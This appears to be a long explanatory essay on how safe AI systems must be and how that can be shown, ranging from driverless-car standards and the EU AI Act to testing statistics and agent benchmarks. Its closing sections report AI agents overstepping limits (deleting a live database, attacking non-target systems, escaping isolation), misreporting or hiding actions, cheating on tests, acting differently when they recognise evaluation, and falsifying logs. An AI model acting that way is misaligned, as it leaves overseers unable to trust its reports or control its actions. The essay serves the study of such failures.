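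The phrase resembles one in older British law, which defines careless driving as falling below the standard of a "competent and careful driver". Courts can apply that standard to one person's conduct afterward, but engineers need a more definite one. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping provides it for a few situations. When another car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid any crash that a careful driver could have avoided. In one of the regulation's models, such a driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

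Regulators can also express a human benchmark as a number. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. American drivers are involved in between three and four deaths over the same number of hours, based on about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

### What the public asks for

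Surveys suggest that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people in China scenarios with different rates of traffic deaths and asked whether they would accept the risk. Some read about human drivers and the rest about self-driving cars. The researchers compared the death rates at which equal shares of the two groups accepted the risk, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. The risk from self-driving cars would have to be about 100 times lower than the existing traffic risk for half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

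Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons in three experiments with 4,566 participants, reported in *How safe is safe enough?* One reason was that people dislike handing decisions to algorithms. Another was that most people think they drive better than average. A man who believes he is safer than 80% of drivers will see no benefit in a car that is safer than 70% of them, even if he is only an average driver. Telling people about these biases did little to remove them.

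Bias may only partly explain why people ask more of a machine. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks of different technologies and estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. A passenger in a self-driving car has given up control, and a pedestrian in front of it never agreed to the risk, so it is not irrational to ask more of the machine.

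Survey answers are a weak guide to what people will accept. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had provided more than 10 million paid rides by May 2025, and probably few of its passengers waited for proof that the cars were 100 times safer. But those passengers chose to ride, so their behavior is little evidence of what pedestrians will accept.

### The case for early deployment, and for waiting

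Waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars may lead to more deaths in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to count these deaths by modelling hundreds of possible futures. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over several decades, early deployment saved more lives in every future they examined, and hundreds of thousands more in some. Cars that arrive sooner also start improving sooner and replace human drivers for longer.

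Liu and colleagues' respondents wanted a self-driving car to be four to five times as safe as a human driver before they would even tolerate it. Such a car would cause 75% to 80% fewer deaths, which is close to the 75% option that RAND advises against.

The best argument for waiting is that early crashes could turn the public against the technology. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and self-driving cars would cover a tenth of the miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. If a scandal in those years then delayed cars that are 90% safer by another five years, the delay would lead to 18,000 more deaths. On these figures, early deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of such a scandal is below one in nine. The threshold would be higher if driving on public roads makes the cars better, as the RAND model assumes.

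There has been one real test of whether a scandal would stop the driverless taxi industry. In October 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the service about a year later, but Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and expanded. The backlash fell mainly on Cruise, which had the accident and was slow to disclose the details. That is some reason to think a scandal need not stop the whole industry, though a death caused by a fault common to several companies' cars could bring a wider backlash.

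Another objection to RAND's 10% rule is that a 10% advantage is very hard to demonstrate before large numbers of the cars are on the road. A regulator who wants to be confident that the cars are safer at all may have to require a larger advantage, or let a small fleet drive first and monitor the results. I would give this objection more weight than the surveys, because a staged rollout keeps most of the benefit that Kalra and Groves describe.

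### The EU's "appropriate" level

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers uses from exam marking to medical devices. No single failure rate would make sense for all of them, so the Act sorts them into classes. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It attaches detailed duties to "high-risk" uses, requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. The high-risk uses fall into two groups. Annex III covers the first, for which National Law Review gives the examples of employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers the second, which is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

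A system's risk class under the Act depends on its purpose, not on its error rate. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two legal tools. The Act treats a program that proposes a settlement between two parties as high-risk, but not a chatbot that advises one of them. Yet someone who relies on the chatbot's bad advice may lose a case they should have won.

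The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. The provider must also reduce the risks until what remains is "acceptable". The Act gives no figure for "appropriate" or "acceptable", and the technical standards meant to fill in the details are late. Human oversight is a separate duty. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider itself assesses whether it has complied.

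The delay has changed the timetable. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted them the following July. It blames late standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess compliance. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
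| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk products under Annex I |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruitment program sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

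The EU presents the AI Act as a way to make AI trustworthy and so win people's trust, but Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that it conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Experts and companies can decide that a risk is acceptable without the agreement of the people exposed to it, but trust comes in degrees and varies with the user, the task and the institution behind the system. A regulator's approval may leave citizens trusting a poor system too much or a good one too little.

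The best reply is that a law has to draw a line somewhere, and that this line is only a minimum. A system can be trustworthy without anyone trusting it, and a low risk of harm is clearly part of what makes it trustworthy. The Act's duties would also be the same if it had never used the word "trustworthy". These points answer the complaint that the EU has misunderstood trust, but not the worry about the pass mark. Two recruitment programs may both comply even if one makes twice as many mistakes as the other, and an employer who knows only that both are legal has no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

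The reply also doesn't say who should decide what is acceptable. Kieslich and colleagues criticise the EU for leaving this largely to companies, which have an interest in the answer and no duty to consult the people affected. They surveyed 488 Germans about the two legal tools and found that ordinary people could name and weigh a wide range of risks and benefits, though a survey cannot settle what level of risk to allow. Their call to involve the public is much like the one Layfield's report made to nuclear regulators 40 years earlier.

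### Thresholds for the most capable models

Deciding how safe is safe enough is harder for the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators fear that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but they have no accident record from which to estimate the chance and no careful and competent human to compare the model with.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set a limit. A *risk threshold* limits the risk itself. For example, a model might be barred from raising the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, that a model must not have without extra safeguards.

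Risk thresholds address what people care about, but using them requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed, and how much the model would help them. Capability thresholds are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable risk. Their caution about risk estimates matches the FAA's treatment of software.

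Without the first step, however, readers cannot tell from a capability threshold how much risk its author accepts. The same capability is also more dangerous in some settings than in others. For example, a company can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that anyone can download.

Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new ones, needs safeguards even during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in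 damage, but does not specify an acceptable probability of such harm.

Governments have so far left that figure to the companies as well. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks developers to define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. Developers may also include estimates of the risk itself. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, which include a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. HSE's criterion for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of one in 5,000 a year, a limit that California leaves to developers.

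## Can the required reliability be demonstrated, and do current systems have it?

A required level of reliability is useful only if someone can find out whether a system meets it. The translator can check some pages of the brochures and count the bad ones. But if the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, counting failures would take longer than the aircraft will be in service.

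### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to copy handwritten prescriptions into its records, and will accept it only if it gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 wrong. The hospital tries it on N prescriptions and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^N. The hospital wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a system below the standard would rarely pass:

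(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, which means N ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so N is about 3/p. This is called the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in n, a tester needs about 3n trials without a failure, which for the hospital means about 30,000 prescriptions.

A system that only just meets the requirement, getting exactly 1 prescription in 10,000 wrong, has a 5% chance of completing the test without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 285,000, some 28 times better than the hospital asked for. Allowing one mistake gives systems that exceed the requirement a better chance of passing, but the test then needs about 47,000 prescriptions.

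The trials must also be independent and resemble the real work. Rewording 300 prescriptions a hundred times each produces 30,000 trials, but these provide little more evidence than the original 300. Accuracy on typed forms from one ward is a poor guide to accuracy on handwritten ones from another. Somebody also has to recognise the mistakes. If the checker spots only 60% of them, as the translator did with her faulty pages, the hospital needs 50,000 clean results. Checking more results won't reveal a kind of mistake that the checker never spots.

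*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

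Demonstrating reliability takes the fewest miles when the cars have a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to assess injury rates. Safer cars take longer to assess because they have fewer failures to count.

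| Use | Failures must be rarer than | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales brochure, unchecked | 1 in 17 pages | 50 pages |
| Infusion pump instructions, unchecked | 1 in 49 pages | 150 pages |
| Prescriptions | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Driving, deaths only | 1 in 92 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

### Where testing runs out

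Engineers met this problem long before AI, in the software that controls aircraft, trains and reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

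t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run without failure for as long again as it already has. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Observers who start out optimistic can be satisfied sooner, but only by relying on their optimism. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a team that wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to start out believing that the program will last a million hours.

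Littlewood and Strigini examine possible sources of that belief, including a long record of debugging. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a military-style command and control program, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. The rest take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

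The developer's track record is another possible source of evidence. If all n of its past projects met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure, impressive for a building contractor but not good enough for a reactor.

Redundancy also helps less than it seems to, because redundant systems tend to fail together. If three programs each failed independently once in 100 runs, all three would fail together once in a million runs. But Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments in which separately written programs failed together much more often than that kind of calculation predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model also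 tended to fail together, so multiplying the agents' individual failure rates does not give the reliability of the team.

Mathematical proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the world correctly. A program that marks tumours hardly has a specification, because nobody can write down exactly what every tumour looks like.

None of this rules out ultra-reliable software, but it is hard to know beforehand that a system will be that reliable. The Bell telephone switches of the 1980s, which ran complex software, reportedly kept downtime to three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the idea that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated. How much anyone can show depends on the system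 and the testing budget, and cheap computers now allow enormous numbers of simulated tests. It can still be doubted whether the simulator is accurate and whether failures are identified correctly.

Requirements have become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the one for a later British reactor design at most once in a billion. In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method could validate such levels of reliability in complex software. Looking back later, they said the remaining choices were to deploy such a system with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a less strict requirement and defend it openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

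### Errors over many steps

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, may take 100 steps to book a trip or repair a program. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, the agent has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of completing it. To finish 99% of such tasks, each step must succeed about 99.99% of the time. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 steps without an error, which is 300 whole tasks in a row.

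This arithmetic underestimates how many tasks an agent will finish if it catches its own mistakes. An agent that repairs nine in ten errors before they do any harm would finish 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. The arithmetic also underestimates the completion rate if errors cluster, because the same number of errors then spoils fewer tasks.

Tasks measured in time behave similarly. If a model fails at a constant rate per minute of work, the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The tasks it completes 99% of the time are about 1/69 as long. A model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes.

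METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes task lengths of this kind, based on how long skilled people take. In March 2025 it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, could complete 50% of tasks that took people a little under an hour, but reached 80% only on tasks that took about 15 minutes. The task length fell somewhat more than a constant failure rate would imply. Newer models can complete far longer tasks. A task length at 50% success describes what a model can sometimes do, so someone who plans to leave the model unattended needs to know the task length at 99% success or better.

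Completion rates also don't show whether agents stay within their authority. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with hierarchies in which agents hand work to other agents. In some of these, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain grew longer, even when they completed more of the tasks.

### A case with enough miles

Driverless taxis have built up the kind of record that most AI systems lack. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences and percentages imply roughly these counts:

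| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the difference between 3 and 58 is far too large to be luck. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

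Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the official reports of automated vehicles' crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, which suggests that the earlier figure meant little.

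It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but at the rate they give for human drivers on such streets, only about one would be expected over that distance, and a third of the time there would be none. Over 271 million miles, about six would be expected, so Waymo's cars would be clearly better than human drivers only if they had been in at most one. Cars that have so few serious crashes probably kill fewer people too, but this inference would fail if the cars had some rare way of killing people that seldom causes lesser injuries.

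The comparison with human drivers uses an average that includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. Britain's standard is the careful and competent driver, whose crash rate Waymo cannot calculate because nobody records how many miles such people drive. This hardly matters for serious crashes, because careful drivers would have to be nearly 20 times safer than average to match Waymo's count. For injuries of any kind, they would have to be five or six times safer, which also seems unlikely.

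Other assumptions matter a little more. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the benchmark to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company also adjusts for which parts of a city its cars drive in, but not for the time of day. Its cities get almost no snow. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo had nobody inside. A crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk, which lowers the injury count even if the driving is no better.

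Waymo's cars crash less and injure fewer people than average drivers do, in the cities and conditions where they operate. Nobody can make the same comparison for its competitors, because they publish little or nothing about their mileage. This evidence also didn't exist when Waymo first removed the human driver. The company bases each release on a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by test results, and later uses the crash record to check whether the argument was right.

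### How consistent are AI agents?

General-purpose agents have no comparable record. There are incidents, such as a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, but nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one that went wrong. Researchers have to rely on tests. Rabanser and colleagues, who list the Replit case among their reasons for doubting ordinary benchmarks, ran the broadest test of reliability as distinct from average success. They used twelve metrics in four groups:

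| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
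| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the breaches are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with an agent that can issue refunds and change bookings. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tools that failed a fifth of the time.

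Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much further. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. (The overall score leaves out safety.)

Consistency was the most persistent weakness. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of going about a task. An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, which is enough for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the best. But it will succeed all five times only about a third of the time, which is too unreliable for an airline whose agent pays out a refund on every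 attempt.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence in every one, its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

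Chatbots raise a similar problem when they guess. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first says it doesn't know 18 times and gives two false answers, while the second gives 20 false answers. Their accuracy is the same, but their *hallucination rate*, meaning the share of those 20 questions they answered wrongly instead of declining, is 10% for the first and 100% for the second. Pan and colleagues would count saying "I don't know" as reliable behaviour, because it shows the user where a human needs to step in.

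The models handled broken tools and altered formats well, but several still had trouble with reworded instructions. This is odd, because rewording seems a smaller disturbance than a failed tool. Safety improved, with the newest models breaking the airline's rules much less often than earlier ones. Most breaches were low or moderate in severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

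Some of the apparent stagnation may be due to models improving on hard tasks, which can lower their consistency scores. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that fails all five attempts scores a perfect 1, while a better model that succeeds on three of the five scores 0.04. A user still can't depend on a model that succeeds three times in five.

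Rabanser and colleagues list further limitations. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they ran each model in only one software set-up per benchmark. They used another language model to judge safety breaches, and their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also used settings that minimise randomness where available, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

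The number of runs is another limitation. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. Even if an agent had succeeded in all of them, the rule of three would support, at best, 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 43 runs, and the evidence is weaker than that because repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Tests of this size can expose an unreliable agent, but they cannot show that an agent is reliable enough for work in which one failure in a thousand is too many.

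### Why a demonstrated level may not last

All of these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini made this point about the RAND calculation in a message to an engineers' mailing list, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He thinks RAND's conclusion is right for someone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident, provided neither the car nor the pattern of driving changes.

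AI systems change often. Suppose the hospital tests its prescription reader on live work, at 300 prescriptions a day, and the supplier updates the underlying model every three months. The hospital gets through about 27,000 prescriptions between updates, so it cannot complete the 30,000 it needs for any one version. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested. After any change to the model, prompt, tools or documents the system consults, operators should record the change and retest whatever it affects.

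A developer's record provides some evidence about the safety of an updated system, although even a small software update could in principle make the system much less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% reduction with earlier studies, which found 64% for Google's self-driving car project and 55% for Waymo, its successor. They take this as a sign that the company has maintained its safety level as the technology developed and spread to new areas. This is evidence about how Waymo works and a reason to expect the next version to be about as safe, but it is weaker evidence than miles driven by that version.

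New surroundings can have the same effect as a new model. No test set includes a drug that came onto the market last month or the handwriting of a newly hired doctor. Littlewood and Strigini observed that there was no way to convert a program's measured reliability in one environment into a figure for another, and warned that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at the next.

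Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose the inputs. A system that fails on one input in a million is excellent in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that input can make it fail every time. Pan and colleagues describe attacks in which an outsider steers an agent's later behavior by planting text in its stored memory or in documents it will retrieve. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their tests. A failure rate measured in representative trials does not apply when an opponent is searching for inputs that cause failure. Even without an attacker, the measured rate can be misleading if the model behaves differently under test.

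### Which uses can be evidenced today

When failures are fairly common and easy to recognise, anyone willing to check enough of an AI's work can get good evidence of its reliability. If an AI in fact translates 97% of brochure pages correctly, checking about 300 pages will usually show that it beats the required 94%. A hospital can test an X-ray-reading program on old scans whose diagnoses it already knows, without putting patients at risk.

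Archives can also help with the problem of updates, because the hospital could test each new version of the prescription reader on 30,000 past prescriptions in a few hours. The archive would have to be more accurate than the AI, which is hard to achieve at an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The hospital would also have to keep the archive from the supplier so that nobody could tune the system to it.

Driverless taxis show that reliability can still be demonstrated when failures are too rare for advance testing. If operators record every failure and the early risk is tolerable, a limited deployment can supply the evidence. This works for a company with hundreds of millions of similar miles, but it would not work for a firm that gives an agent free use of its email, accounts and customer records, where no two tasks are alike and a single mistake may be irreversible. On present evidence, nobody can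 show that a general-purpose agent is reliable enough for that.

The firm can narrow the job instead. If the agent may only issue refunds of up to $50, its tasks will be similar, its mistakes will cost little, and a few thousand cases will be enough to produce a usable error rate. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that the required reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but still be unacceptable working alone.

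Testing will not show that a failure is rarer than one in many millions, however good the system is. Engineers who face such requirements limit what any one failure can do. The FAA, for example, forbids designs in which a single fault can destroy an aircraft. An AI system that can cause a catastrophe by itself would not meet that rule.

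## Can an AI system be trusted to behave well where it cannot be tested?

Tests of competence work because mistakes don't depend on whether anyone is watching. A program that misses small tumours on X-rays in a trial will miss them on the ward too. Moral trust is the expectation that a system will act honestly and within its limits. It needs different evidence, because a system may behave well when tested and badly elsewhere.

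Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent access to patient records and email so that it can book appointments. The agent might open files it doesn't need, or mark a referral as sent without sending it. A test that checks only the booking system would count that referral as a success. Unlike an ordinary mistake, successful cheating raises the test score, so a good score alone can't rule it out.

### If the model recognises the test

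Suppose the agent exceeds its permissions in a share m of real tasks, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share r of tests. The testers will then measure a rate of

m × (1 − r)

If the agent oversteps in 1 real task in 100 but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see 1 breach in 1,000 tests. To show with 95% confidence that real breaches are rarer than 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 clean trials if the agent never recognised a test and 30,000 if it recognised 90% of them, and no number of trials would be enough if it recognised every test.

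The hospital doesn't know r, and estimating it is hard because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. There is good reason to think r matters. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the group's earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. METR (2026), the research group that measures task lengths, disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on test recognition.

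Test results are therefore better evidence of bad behaviour than of good behaviour. If a model often cheats under test, it has a real problem, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that rarely cheats may be well-behaved or may only be good at spotting tests.

### How often models cheat

Leading models differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.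 In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it.

A low average cheating rate can hide a high rate in one scenario. Across 25 scenarios, a model would average 0.8% if it cheated in 1 run in 125 in all of them, or if it cheated in a fifth of the runs in one and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know which pattern produced the average.

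Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its own capability tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concentrates on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The model may attack only certain targets and must follow certain rules. AISI used another AI model to read the records of each attempt and flag breaches. Every model it analysed tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the test software for the answer. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the flagging model may have missed some cases.

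A mistake in AISI's setup made one task impossible to solve. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models afterwards did not reliably uncover the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. A referral that never went out harms the hospital's patient whether or not the model misunderstood the rule. The difference matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but may do nothing about a model that understands the rule and breaks it. AISI also saw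 some models consider in writing whether an action would be cheating, then go ahead.

Agents that work together may behave worse than any of them would alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated more on new work. Given a fresh problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing beforehand.

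Something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Of these, 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to understand the automated scorer for the test they were taking. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. If the hospital's booking agent will work alongside 50 others, the hospital shouldn't rely on a cheating rate measured on one agent alone.

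### Looking inside the model, and looking at its record

Behaviour under test can mislead, so researchers also examine how a model arrives at its behaviour. The simplest method is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works towards an answer. This can expose a plan to cheat, as it did in some of AISI's cases. But a chain of thought that shows no sign of cheating is weak evidence that the model did not cheat. In AISI's experiments, models often cheated without writing anything about it, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, rarely produced any reasoning for the actions in question because it controls how much reasoning it writes.

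Interpretability research examines the numerical activity inside the network. In principle, it could show that a model had detected a test even when it wrote nothing about it, which would help with estimating r. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, an interpretability company, to monitor and debug its training runs using this approach. But researchers can miss patterns they don't know how to look for, so failing to find a pattern of deception does not establish that there is none. No one can yet turn such findings into a failure rate that the hospital could compare with its required level.

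A record of past use avoids the problem of test recognition, since the tasks are real. But people report only what they notice, so the record would miss any misbehaviour that an AI successfully concealed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121, or 3.4%, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour without a count of successful tasks. They do show what kinds of things go wrong, including destructive actions (622 reports) and unauthorised access (237).

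The other weakness is that the record covers only situations that have already come up. If an agent has booked appointments honestly for a year but has never had the chance to alter the audit of its own bookings, its record gives little evidence of how it would behave with that power.

### One risk report, from its conclusion to its weakest premise

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers combine several in a *safety case*, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo builds one before each release, and aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and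 acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

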